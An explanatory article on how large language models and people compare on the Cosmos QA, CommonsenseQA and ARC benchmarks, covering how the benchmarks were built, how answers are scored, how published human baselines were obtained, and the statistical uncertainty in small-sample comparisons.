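# How large language models compare with people on commonsense question-answering benchmarks

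## What do Cosmos QA, CommonsenseQA and ARC ask?

Commonsense question answering is an area of artificial intelligence research that tests whether a computer program can answer questions most people find easy because they know how the everyday world works. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to compare programs with each other and with people. Cosmos QA, CommonsenseQA and ARC are three well-known benchmarks, published in 2018 and 2019. Developers now use them to test large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text and can then answer questions in words.

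ARC here is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions from the Allen Institute for AI. It is different from ARC-AGI, a set of abstract analogy puzzles that began with François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019).

### What researchers mean by common sense

*Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021) defines commonsense knowledge as the information people typically have that helps them make sense of everyday situations, for example that lemons are sour or that you usually turn the knob before opening a door. Commonsense reasoning is the use of this knowledge to do ordinary tasks. According to *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023), people seldom reach commonsense conclusions by deduction, but draw them from the best information they have and withdraw them when they learn more. Someone who sees a wet street might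 conclude that it has rained, then drop the idea on noticing a street-cleaning truck.

People rarely write down commonsense knowledge because everybody already has it, which makes it hard for a program to learn from text. Douglas Lenat, who started the commonsense database Cyc, gave the example that you have to be awake to eat, and observed that even children's encyclopedias are unlikely to include such statements.

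Benchmark makers have mostly defined common sense loosely. Do, Li and colleagues (2024) surveyed earlier definitions in *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* and found that most recent papers gave between a sentence and a paragraph, with no features that distinguish common sense from other knowledge. Almost all of them relied on a 2004 paper about ConceptNet, a large public database of everyday facts. That paper describes common sense as the millions of basic facts and understandings that most people possess. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), who introduced CommonsenseQA in *COMMONSENSEQA*, even list scientific facts among the common sense and background knowledge that people draw on. DARPA, the US defence research agency whose Machine Common Sense programme helped fund Cosmos QA, defined common sense as what nearly all people share and what one can expect of them "without need for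 debate", as quoted in *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base* (2020).

Do and colleagues define common sense more narrowly. They separate it from what they call referenced knowledge, which somebody has recorded or proved, such as a definition, a law or a measurement. For example, it is common sense that mountains are high, but referenced knowledge that Mount Fuji is 3,776 metres high. Three annotators with research experience in the field sorted 100 CommonsenseQA questions on this basis. Their judgements were best predicted by whether people can learn the knowledge from their own experience and whether it rests on shared belief. They judged that 27% of the questions, give or take 9 points, needed referenced knowledge. Huang, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *COSMOS QA*, had listed the same benchmark as 100% common sense, so the figure depends heavily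 on how common sense is defined.

The distinction between commonsense and referenced knowledge may matter for models too, though the evidence is thin. Do and colleagues sorted 300 questions into the two types and gave them to four LLMs. Gemini-Pro, for instance, got 80.6% of the referenced questions right and 75.5% of the commonsense ones, while the gap for ChatGPT was only 1 point. If about 80 of the 300 questions were referenced, that is too few to tell a 5-point gap from chance.

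### Why the tests are multiple choice

In a multiple-choice test, researchers call the option marked as correct the gold answer and the wrong options distractors. Good distractors sound plausible. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces the format to a Kansas reading test of 1914 and credits automatic scoring with its later spread through schools. Language researchers adopted the format from human exams for much the same reason, and it also lets people and programs take the same test.

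A program can instead answer in its own words, but then people have to mark the answers. Huang and colleagues tried this with GPT-2, an early LLM, and needed three people to judge the answers to each of 200 questions. Researchers also wanted larger tests than the ones experts had carefully written. The Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to, had only 150 examples when Talmor and colleagues began building their test. Paid online workers could write thousands of multiple-choice questions.

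The multiple-choice format is a problem when several answers are reasonable. Balepur and colleagues cite a question about Ash, who retakes a failed test and makes up for it. The answer marked correct is that Ash feels accomplished, but the people who rated the options found "proud" more plausible. Choosing from a list also shows only that the test taker can recognise a good answer, not produce one.

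### Cosmos QA

Cosmos QA tests what a reader infers from a short personal story. Huang and colleagues took passages of 30 to 150 words from a collection of more than 1.6 million blog entries about everyday events. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read a passage and wrote up to two questions about it, each with one or two correct answers and three wrong ones. Huang and colleagues encouraged questions about causes, effects, facts about the people and things in the story, and what would have happened if events had gone differently. They also recommended wrong answers that reused words from the passage and correct answers that mostly avoided them, to make word-matching a poor strategy.

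In one Cosmos QA passage, the writer finds it humbling to need help getting dressed every morning, tying shoes and putting up hair, and says that every menial task takes enormous effort. The question is why the writer might need this help. The options are that the writer dislikes putting effort into such tasks, has a physical disability, or is bad at doing hair, and "None of the above". The correct answer is the disability, which the passage never mentions. Readers can infer it because the writer is an adult, finds the situation frustrating and would rather do these things alone. In a sample of 500 questions, Huang and colleagues judged that 93.8% required common sense in addition to the text, and they found that more than 83% of correct answers do not appear in the passage.

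Three further workers then tried each question. Huang and colleagues kept the 33,219 questions for which at least two workers picked the intended answer and all three found the passage, question and answers satisfactory. For another 2,369, at least one worker thought that the answer was obvious without the passage or that the question needed no common sense. They kept these too, but replaced the correct option with "None of the above", which became the correct answer. A program trained on such questions might learn that this option is always correct, so they also put it in place of the weakest distractor in 70% of the other questions. The finished benchmark has 35,588 four-option questions on 21,886 passages, and "None of the above" is correct for 6.7% of the questions.

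### CommonsenseQA

CommonsenseQA has no passages. Its questions are built from ConceptNet, which stores everyday facts, such as that a gambler is capable of losing money, as pairs of concepts joined by a named relation. Talmor and colleagues picked a starting concept and three others with the same relation to it. For "river" and the location relation, they picked "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". A worker then wrote three questions about rivers, each with a different one of the three as its only right answer. All three go equally well with "river", so the worker had to add a detail that separates them, and using that detail to choose the answer takes everyday knowledge.

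One of the river questions asks where a person can stand to see water falling without getting wet. The correct answer is "bridge", and the distractors are "waterfall", "valley", "stream" and "bottom". The worker added the last two in a final step, taking one from the related concepts in ConceptNet and making up the other, which brought every question to five options. "Waterfall" is the option most closely associated with falling water, so a program that relies on word association will tend to choose it, while someone who imagines standing at the foot of a waterfall will rule it out because they would get wet.

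Talmor and colleagues measured how much of the difficulty comes from these near misses. BERT, a language model from 2018, got 55.9% of the questions right after training on the benchmark. When the researchers replaced the distractors with random ConceptNet concepts and trained BERT again, it got 92.3%.

The final CommonsenseQA set has 12,247 of the 16,242 questions that workers drafted. Two other workers checked each question, and it stayed in the set if at least one of them answered correctly. Cosmos QA was stricter, requiring correct answers from two out of three. CommonsenseQA is also narrower than its name suggests, since 47% of the questions came from the location relation and ten of the 122 contributors wrote more than 85% of them.

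### ARC

ARC is a set of 7,787 science questions from real exams, collected by Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* The questions have no diagrams and were written for American grades 3 to 9, or pupils of roughly 8 to 13. Nearly all have four options. About two thirds came from one anonymous provider and the rest mostly from state exams. Clark and colleagues preferred exam questions because they vary in difficulty and require many kinds of language and inference. But they knew that examiners write for children and that simple programs could already answer a large part of earlier exam collections, so a rising score might reflect progress on the easy questions alone.

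They therefore ran two simple programs over the whole set. One searched a large body of web text for a sentence that matched the question together with an option. The other measured word association with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that two phrases occur within ten words of each other, and p(x) p(y) is what that probability would be if the phrases occurred independently. The program chose the option whose phrases had the highest average association with those of the question. The 5,197 questions that at least one program got right form the Easy Set, and the 2,590 that both got wrong form the Challenge Set.

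ARC's Easy Set includes a question about which property of air a barometer measures, since many web pages state that barometers measure air pressure. The Challenge Set includes "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?", with the options luster, mass, weight and hardness. The correct answer is luster, but Clark and colleagues found no sentence on the web stating that luster can be determined by looking. "Mineral" and "hardness" often occur together, which misled the association program.

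"Challenge" thus means that the questions were hard for two programs from 2018. They are not necessarily hard for pupils, and the examiners' grade levels provide no evidence that they are. Both sets have a similar spread of grades, with eighth-grade questions making up 41% of each.

ARC questions mostly require knowledge taught in school. In *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) had at least three annotators label each of 192 Challenge questions by the knowledge it requires. Basic facts were the most common label, followed by causes and processes, and definitions were also frequent. The same annotators agreed no better than chance on what kind of reasoning the questions require, even though ARC stands for AI2 Reasoning Challenge.

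ARC relies more on school knowledge than the other two. The Cosmos QA question about the writer's mornings requires reading the passage but no special training. The CommonsenseQA river question has no passage and relies on what most people know about rivers and bridges. The ARC mineral question depends on a word that pupils learn in science class. *The Odyssey of Commonsense Causality* (2024) does not count knowledge acquired through specific education as common sense, and by that standard much of ARC does not test common sense. The division is not strict, though, since ARC also asks where a sidewalk feels hottest on a clear day, and CommonsenseQA asks how many hours there are in a day.

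### How researchers score the answers

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the test taker picks the gold answer. Random guessing would produce an accuracy of 25% with four options and 20% with five, which is called the chance level. A score also depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. Researchers express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, the range of true accuracies that fits the result. For an accuracy p on n questions, the interval is roughly p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n). The table shows the interval for a score of 90% on the questions usually held back for testing. For CommonsenseQA, it counts the public development questions, which *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses to test its models.

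| Benchmark | Options | Chance level | Questions scored | 95% interval at a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos QA | 4 | 25% | 7,000 | ± 0.7 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 20% | 1,221 | ± 1.7 points |
| ARC Easy Set | mostly 4 | 25% | 2,376 | ± 1.2 points |
| ARC Challenge Set | mostly 4 | 25% | 1,172 | ± 1.7 points |

Talmor and colleagues tested people on 100 questions. With a sample of that size, the confidence interval around a score of 90% widens to about ± 6 points.

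Scores also depend on how much help a model gets beforehand. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the LLM GPT-3, defines the usual terms. In zero-shot testing, the model receives an instruction and the question, with no solved examples. In few-shot testing, the prompt also contains some solved examples, typically 10 to 100 in that paper's experiments, but the model does not change. In fine-tuning, developers change the model by continuing its training on the benchmark's own practice questions, of which Cosmos QA supplies 25,588. BERT's 55.9% on CommonsenseQA is a fine-tuned score.

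Brown and colleagues regard testing with one example, or sometimes none, as the fairest comparison with people, who can usually start from a brief instruction. A fine-tuned model has seen thousands of questions from the same source and may have learned the question writers' habits, which can raise its score without improving its common sense.

Scores also depend on how the model gives its answer. In the symbol format, the prompt contains the question and all the options, labelled by letter, and the model's answer is the letter to which it assigns the highest probability. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question. The testers compute the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation, adjust for length, and take the highest. Lee and colleagues tested 22 LLMs zero-shot in both formats. Average accuracy was 77.8% with letters and 41.5% with cloze scoring on the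 ARC Challenge Set, and 69.4% and 39.7% on CommonsenseQA. Adding up to ten worked examples narrowed such gaps but generally did not close them.

Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, explains why cloze scoring works so poorly for ARC. One question asks which of several things most likely has the greatest mass, and one option is a puppy. Whether "puppy" is right depends on whether the other options are lizards or elephants, but under cloze scoring the model isn't shown the other options. Borchmann estimates that 31% of ARC Challenge questions depend on the other options in this way. "None of the above", which is an option in some Cosmos QA questions, raises the same difficulty, and *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, lists it as an absolute limitation of cloze scoring.

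People taking these tests see all the options, so only scores from the symbol format are comparable with theirs. Developers do not always state which format they used for their published scores. Meta reported 57.4% on the Challenge Set for its model Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, a gain of more than 35 points. Borchmann reran both models and concluded that Meta had switched formats. With the options shown to both models, the scores were 79.6% and 91.3%, a gain of about 12 points.

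## Where do the published human scores come from?

Researchers who introduce a benchmark often test people on it to show that the questions are answerable, and later papers compare models with this human baseline. ARC came out without one, but Huang and colleagues reported 94.0% for Cosmos QA, and Talmor and colleagues reported 88.9% for CommonsenseQA. Both figures are the scores of small groups voting on each question, so they are probably higher than what a typical person would get alone. The groups also saw only questions that had already passed a check by other people.

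### Cosmos QA and CommonsenseQA

Huang and colleagues drew 200 questions at random from the Cosmos QA test set and had three Mechanical Turk workers answer each one. The majority vote matched the gold answer on 94.0% of the questions, with a 95% interval of roughly 91% to 97%. The workers earned 10 cents per question, so someone who took a minute to read the passage and answer would have made $6 an hour.

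Huang and colleagues also took all 7,000 Cosmos QA test questions from the workers they identified as the best question writers, so the test set is not a random sample of the benchmark. "None of the above" is the correct answer to 8.4% of the test questions, or about 17 in a sample of 200. The researchers added this option after the checkers had finished, so nobody had checked those questions in their final form before the human test.

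For CommonsenseQA, Talmor and colleagues sampled 100 questions and collected five answers to each from workers who had not helped write the questions. They set no qualification test and did not restrict the task to "master" workers, Amazon's label for people with a strong record. The majority vote scored 88.9%, which is puzzling because a score on 100 questions should be a whole percentage. One question may have been dropped, leaving 88 correct out of 99, or ties may have received partial credit. Talmor and colleagues do not explain the figure or say how they settled ties, which can easily happen when five people choose among five options.

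### ARC

Clark and colleagues tested only programs on ARC and did not collect pupils' results, which exam boards may hold for some of the questions. A 2024 questionnaire by Krause and Stolzenburg included ARC questions and is one later source of human answers.

A human score of 80% for ARC still appears in material from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and ran a widely used public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. The company replaced the ranking with a harder one in 2024. The post announcing the change, *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, lists ARC among the benchmarks on which models were reaching "baseline human performance". In a chart of the top scores over time, Hugging Face drew a dotted line at 80% labelled "ARC human baseline" and gave no source. The archive page for the old ranking, *Open LLM Leaderboard v1*, confirms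 that the ARC test in that ranking is the Challenge Set of the AI2 benchmark, but the only human score on the page is for a different test.

The 80% may come from confusing two benchmarks called ARC. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023), a study of inductive reasoning in language models, cites a 2021 experiment by Johnson and colleagues in which people solved 80% of a selection of abstract puzzles from Chollet's ARC. The match could be a coincidence, and there is no evidence linking Hugging Face's line to that experiment. Either way, the 80% is not evidence of how well people answer school science questions.

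Even with a sound human score, the chart would not compare models and people fairly. The best model on it reached 79.86% in May 2024, just under the line. But the leaderboard used cloze scoring, which doesn't show models the answer options. People see the options, and models generally score much higher when they can see them too.

### What voting does to a score

Majority-vote accuracy is the share of questions on which the most common answer among several people matches the gold answer. Individual accuracy is the average share that one person answers correctly. Majority-vote accuracy is usually higher, because two attentive people can outvote a careless one.

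The size of the effect depends on how people's mistakes are related. The simplest case is that each person is right with probability p on every question, independently of the others. A vote of three then succeeds if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The sum is

V₃ = 3p² − 2p³

A vote of five succeeds if at least three people are right:

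V₅ = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

| Individual accuracy | Vote of three | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 75% | 84.4% | 89.6% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 85% | 93.9% | 97.3% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

A vote of three people would reach the published 94.0% on Cosmos QA if each person scored about 85%, and a vote of five would reach the published 88.9% on CommonsenseQA if each scored about 74%. The published scores are 5 points apart, but the implied individual scores are 11 points apart, because a vote of five corrects more mistakes than a vote of three.

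In practice, people's mistakes are not independent, because some questions are flawed. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage. The passage says that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the gold answer is "true". Careful readers will all be marked wrong on this question, so adding more voters will not help.

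If mistakes cluster on certain questions, the individual score is closer to the vote's score than the simple formula implies. Suppose that nobody would choose the gold answer on 10% of the CommonsenseQA questions. The vote would then have to be right on almost 99% of the others, which requires individuals to score about 89% on those questions and about 80% overall. In the extreme case, where everybody always gives the same answer, one person would score 88.9%, the same as the group.

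Ties have the opposite effect. The formula for five voters assumes that an answer needs three votes to win. If the most common answer wins, two votes are enough when the other three people choose three different options. Individual accuracy of only about 70% would then produce a score of 88.9%, assuming mistakes spread evenly over the wrong options. If Talmor and colleagues also settled two-against-two ties at random, the figure falls to about 65%. Ties matter less for Cosmos QA, where settling three-way splits at random lowers the estimate from 85% to about 83%.

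The checking stage of CommonsenseQA gives another rough estimate of human accuracy. For 15% of the draft questions, neither of the two checkers picked the gold answer. If each checker picked it with probability p and their mistakes were independent, then (1 − p)² = 0.15, so p is about 61%. That is lower than the 74% implied by the later vote. Ties and the removal of bad drafts may each explain part of the difference.

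Individual accuracy on CommonsenseQA could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to almost 89%. A model that gets 85% scores below the published human baseline, but it may do much better than the average person who took the test.

Benchmarks that publish more detail show how much the human score depends on the way answers are counted. In *ARCANA* (2026), a test of abstraction and analogy, people solved 69% of the tasks on average, but 96% of the tasks were solved by at least two people. *PsycheMME* (2026), which tests social understanding in videos, reports separate scores for its five annotators, who answered the same 300 questions and scored between 84.3% and 86.7%. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote of the five would have scored about 97%.

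Taking a vote among several people removes mistakes by underpaid or distracted workers, so it better estimates how many questions have an answer that people agree on. This makes it useful for checking the benchmark itself. But a model usually answers alone, so comparing it with a group's vote sets a higher standard than "human performance" suggests. Individual accuracy is the better measure of whether a model does as well as a person, provided that the people were trying.

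### What dropping questions does to a score

Both benchmarks dropped questions that too few checkers answered correctly. Cosmos QA required two correct answers out of three, and CommonsenseQA required one out of two. CommonsenseQA also accepted only writers who had at least 75% of their questions pass. This may be why its final set is about 25% smaller than the set of drafts, although the checks removed only 15% of the drafts.

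This filtering raises human scores whenever some questions are harder or less clear than others. Suppose people get 95% on the good questions, which make up 80% of an invented set, and 30% on the rest. Individual accuracy on the whole set is 82%. The CommonsenseQA rule, which removes questions that both of two checkers miss, raises it to about 88%. The Cosmos QA rule would instead raise it to about 92%. The stricter rule could therefore explain some of the gap between the two published baselines, even if everyday stories are no easier for people than everyday questions.

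*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that should be easy for people without tools, reports human scores from before and after filtering. Four people tried each of 315 candidate tasks, and their individual accuracy was 80.3%. The benchmark's makers removed every task that fewer than three of the four had solved and kept 136 of the rest, on which individual accuracy was 90.8%. Part of this rise is automatic because the same answers were used to select the tasks and to calculate the new score, so no remaining task could score below 75%. Cosmos QA and CommonsenseQA mostly avoid this problem because they collected new answers for the human test. Talmor and colleagues, who created CommonsenseQA, excluded people who had helped write questions, but they do not say whether they also excluded the people who checked them.

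Filtering is reasonable, because a question that nobody can answer is no use in a test, and models benefit from its removal too. But it means that 94.0% and 88.9% describe how people do on questions that other people had already found answerable, not how often people get everyday questions right in general.

### Human baselines on other language tests

Other benchmarks have measured people in different ways. SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tests published in 2019, includes the Winograd schemas and COPA, another well-known test of common sense. COPA describes a situation and asks which of two alternatives is its more plausible cause or effect. Declerck and colleagues traced where the human scores in SuperGLUE came from. The table compares several of these scores with the baselines for Cosmos QA and CommonsenseQA.

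| Benchmark | What it asks | Human score | People and questions | Score describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos QA | What a short story implies | 94.0% | 3 workers on each of 200 questions | Majority vote |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday questions | 88.9% | 5 workers on each of 100 questions | Majority vote |
| COPA | Cause or effect of a situation | 100% | 5 trained workers on each of 100 questions | Majority vote |
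| Winograd schemas | What a pronoun refers to | 100% | 5 trained workers on each of 100 questions | Majority vote |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions on a passage | 89.0% | 5 trained workers on each of 100 questions | Majority vote |
| RTE | Whether one text follows from another | 93.6% | 5 trained workers on each of 500 questions | Majority vote |
| WiC | Whether a word means the same in two sentences | 80.0% | 4 people, 100 questions each | Average person |

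Individual workers could make mistakes and still produce the 100% scores, because each answer was decided by a vote of five. If each worker were right 90% of the time, the group would get a perfect score on 100 questions about two times in five. For six of its ten tasks, including COPA, the Winograd schemas and BoolQ, SuperGLUE also admitted only workers who scored at or above the median on 30 practice questions. Those workers earned $23.75 an hour. CommonsenseQA had no such selection, so its 88.9% and COPA's 100% come from different kinds of people as well as different questions.

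### What methodologists ask for

Declerck and colleagues reviewed claims that language models had become "superhuman", at a time when the best systems outscored people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks. They concluded that the comparisons could not support the claims. People and programs usually answered different sets of questions, with people seeing as little as 3% of the test set. Participants' pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour and was sometimes unknown. Unlike people, programs trained on a benchmark can also learn patterns that help them match wrong answers in the answer key. Declerck and colleagues added that the same weaknesses make it impossible to claim that people are still better. Models have improved greatly since 2023, but this does not make the human scores more reliable.

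They recommend that benchmark makers report how many people took part, how they were recruited, their backgrounds and pay, how many answered each question, and how the separate answers were combined into one score. They also want researchers to train and pay people properly and to publish every individual answer. If individual answers were available for Cosmos QA and CommonsenseQA, readers could calculate individual accuracy instead of guessing it from a vote.

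*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI systems with people across many abilities, recommends testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They should get the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools as the AI system. A few Mechanical Turk workers don't meet this standard. Adults may be a less suitable comparison group for ARC, since they may have forgotten school science such as what a mineral's luster is.

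*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for AI developers' tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, also covers human baselines. Developers who compare a model with people should describe the people and how they were recruited, give their scores, and explain how their test differed from the model's. If there is no human baseline, developers should explain why and offer another point of comparison. Most of this would apply equally well to a commonsense benchmark.

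Current practice falls well short of these standards, at least for tests that combine images and text. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited the papers behind 101 visual question-answering benchmarks. Of these papers, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit for the people it tested, and only one stated the screen resolution.

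Kang and colleagues then measured how much such details matter. They gave 960 questions from ten benchmarks to 153 people under four conditions, cutting most questions to two options. People who saw an image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question got 66.9% right. Those who read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Of the 20 models, 13 beat people under the 80-millisecond limit and only 6 beat people with unlimited time. Restoring the original options on a subset of questions lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points, partly because guessing works less often with more options.

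Written tests have no close counterpart to an 80-millisecond glimpse, so these figures do not carry over directly to Cosmos QA or CommonsenseQA. Kang and colleagues' advice about format does apply to these benchmarks. They recommend giving people and models the same questions, options and scoring, letting people work at their own pace, and reporting how many people answered each question and how much they agreed.

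## What happened when one study tested both people and models?

Krause and Stolzenburg (2024), in *From Data to Commonsense Reasoning*, tested three LLMs on 11 benchmarks and gave questions from ten of them to 81 people instead of relying on published human scores. Llama 3, the best of the three, beat people on all ten. GPT-3.5 and Gemma beat people on Cosmos QA's everyday stories but scored well below them on ARC's science questions. One might expect the reverse if common sense is what models lack. However, people answered only two questions from each benchmark, too few to show that models do relatively better on one benchmark than on another.

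### How the study worked

The 2024 study extends Krause and Stolzenburg (2023), *Commonsense Reasoning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence Using Large Language Models*, which tested only ChatGPT, then running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Krause and Stolzenburg drew 30 random questions from each of 11 benchmarks, 330 in all. In 2024 they kept those results and added two open-source models, Google's Gemma 7B and Meta's Llama 3 70B, which they tested that May. Gemma has 7 billion parameters, the values adjusted during training, and Llama 3 has 70 billion. Krause and Stolzenburg put GPT-3.5 at 175 billion.

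The human test was an online questionnaire with 20 questions, two chosen at random from each of ten benchmarks. Krause and Stolzenburg left out the eleventh, MedMCQA, because they thought its medical exam questions were too hard for people without medical training. One of the ARC questions asked for an example of a solid turning into a liquid. The options were steam turning into water, water into steam, ice into water and water into ice.

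For each question, participants chose an answer and rated how comprehensible the question was. They then saw GPT-3.5's answer and its explanation, which they also rated. This order kept the model's answer from influencing theirs. The questionnaire took about 25 minutes, or 75 seconds per question, including the time to read and rate the explanation.

The study counted only the 81 of its 152 participants whose answers were complete enough. They were 19 to 51 years old, with an average age of 26, and most were university students. Most came from India or Germany, and most described their English as advanced or excellent. Krause and Stolzenburg acknowledge that the group was small and that including people of more varied ages and nationalities would strengthen the results.

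The human scores in this study are individual accuracy, unlike the majority votes behind the published baselines for Cosmos QA and CommonsenseQA.

### What the models and people scored

The table shows each model's accuracy on 30 questions per benchmark. The human column gives a number or a range where the study's text allows one.

| Benchmark | What it asks | Options | People | GPT-3.5 | Gemma | Llama 3 |
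|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story Cloze Test | Which ending fits a short story | 2 | 55–73% | 93.3% | 83.3% | 100% |
| CREAK | Whether a claim about a particular person or thing is true | 2 | below 93% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| CODAH | How a sentence about a situation continues | 4 | below 97% | 80.0% | 66.7% | 96.7% |
| COM2SENSE | Whether an everyday statement is true | 2 | below 93% | 76.7% | 76.7% | 93.3% |
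| Cosmos QA | What a short personal story implies | 4 | about 55% | 76.7% | 66.7% | 100% |
| e-CARE | Cause or effect of an event | 2 | below 80% | 76.7% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| ARC | School science | 4 | 70–93% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 93.3% |
| Social IQa | What people do or feel in social situations | 3 | 55% | 66.7% | 73.3% | 83.3% |
| COPA | Cause or effect of a situation | 2 | below 93% | 63.3% | 83.3% | 93.3% |
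| MedMCQA | Medical entrance exams | 4 | not tested | 60.0% | 60.0% | 93.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday questions without a passage | 5 | 55% or less | 56.7% | 46.7% | 60.0% |
| All 11 benchmarks | | | | 73.3% | 70.9% | 89.7% |

Across the ten benchmarks in the questionnaire, people averaged 69%, against 74% for GPT-3.5, 72% for Gemma and 89% for Llama 3.

Most of the human figures in the table are inferences. Krause and Stolzenburg state the 55% for Social IQa directly. On Cosmos QA, they report that Llama 3 scored 100% and led people by 45 points, so people scored about 55%. This was the largest gap on any benchmark, so people must have scored more than 55% on the Story Cloze Test, where Llama 3 also scored 100%. They scored less than 73% there, because GPT-3.5 was more than 20 points ahead. CommonsenseQA was the hardest benchmark for both people and models, so people scored 55% or lower.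 On ARC, people did "a lot better" than GPT-3.5 and Gemma, which scored 70%, but worse than Llama 3, which scored 93%. The remaining upper limits also follow from Llama 3's lead over people on every benchmark.

The 2023 study had already produced a similar gap on Cosmos QA. Krause's 2024 summary of that work, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Reasoning*, reports that ChatGPT beat people by 19.53 points on Cosmos QA and lost to them by 26.47 points on COPA. The implied human scores are 57.14% and 89.80%, which are exactly 56 and 88 correct answers out of 98. The 49 participants in 2023 gave that many answers to two questions. This confirms that each gap compares a model's score on 30 questions with people's score on two.

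The published figures contain some small errors. For Llama 3 on CODAH, the 2024 paper prints 97.67%, which is impossible on 30 questions. The table above gives 96.67%, or 29 correct, because only 29 correct answers produce the reported overall score of 89.70%. The paper also prints means of 74.33% for GPT-3.5 and 89.00% for Llama 3 on the ten questionnaire benchmarks, but the individual scores average 74.67% and 89.33%. Each of these two differences amounts to one question in 300 and changes none of the conclusions.

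### How much a score on 30 questions can tell

A model that gets 21 of 30 questions right scores 70%, but its accuracy on the whole benchmark could be quite different. Krause and Stolzenburg reported no error bars. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluation results, the field has largely treated scores as exact measurements. Reported error bars can also mislead. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors, which give the typical size of the chance error in a score, are 40 to 60% too small in typical LLM evaluations.

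The usual formula for a 95% interval works poorly on small tests. For Llama 3's perfect score on Cosmos QA, it gives an interval of zero width, as if 30 correct answers proved that the model would never make a mistake. For its 28 of 30 on ARC, the interval runs from 84% to 102%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked the formula on simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions and found that its intervals missed the known true accuracy too often. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time.

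One of the methods they recommend instead is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed score, n is the number of questions and z = 1.96. Adding z²/2n in the numerator and dividing by 1 + z²/n moves the centre of the interval towards 50%, most strongly when n is small. For a score of 21 out of 30, the interval is (0.764 ± 0.176) / 1.128, or 52% to 83%. The next table shows the intervals for the two benchmarks in the study's main contrast.

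| Model | Cosmos QA, correct of 30 | 95% interval | ARC, correct of 30 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23 | 59–88% | 21 | 52–83% |
| Gemma | 20 | 49–81% | 21 | 52–83% |
| Llama 3 | 30 | 89–100% | 28 | 79–98% |

Some differences between the models are clear despite this uncertainty. Llama 3 got seven more ARC questions right than GPT-3.5, and its estimated lead is between about 5 and 42 percentage points even if the two samples are treated as unrelated. GPT-3.5 and Gemma are practically tied, with a difference of eight correct answers over all 330 questions.

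All three models scored about the same on the two benchmarks. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 each got two fewer questions right on ARC than on Cosmos QA, and Gemma got one more, which are differences well within chance. The human score rose from about 55% on Cosmos QA to somewhere between 70% and 93% on ARC. So GPT-3.5 and Gemma went from beating people to trailing them mainly because people did better.

The pattern depends heavily on those human scores. If people had scored 69%, their overall average, on both benchmarks, GPT-3.5 would have beaten them on both, and Gemma would have been 2 points behind on Cosmos QA and 1 point ahead on ARC. If Krause and Stolzenburg had used the published Cosmos QA baseline of 94%, both models would have trailed people there too.

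An LLM can answer the same question differently on different occasions. The researchers acknowledge this further source of chance variation but did not account for it. Asking each question several times and averaging the results would have reduced this variation.

### How much a score on two questions can tell

Each benchmark's human score rests on up to 162 answers, two from each of 81 people, but they cover only two questions. With 162 different questions, a score of 55% would have a 95% interval of about ± 8 points. With only two, a question that is unusually hard or has a doubtful gold answer lowers the score however many people answer it. For example, people would average 55% on Cosmos QA if 95% got one question right and 15% the other, or if slightly more than half got each one right. These results would mean very different things about how well people understand everyday stories.

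Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, offers a way to calculate the effect. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions, and what researchers want to know is the average score on the pool. If each of n questions gets K answers, the variance of the score is

(V + W/K) / n

V is the variance between questions in the probability of a correct answer, and W is the average variance between answers to the same question. The standard error is the square root of the result. Miller derived this for a model that answers each question several times, but it also applies roughly when several people answer each question. Collecting more answers per question reduces only W's contribution to the standard error, so reducing V's contribution requires more questions.

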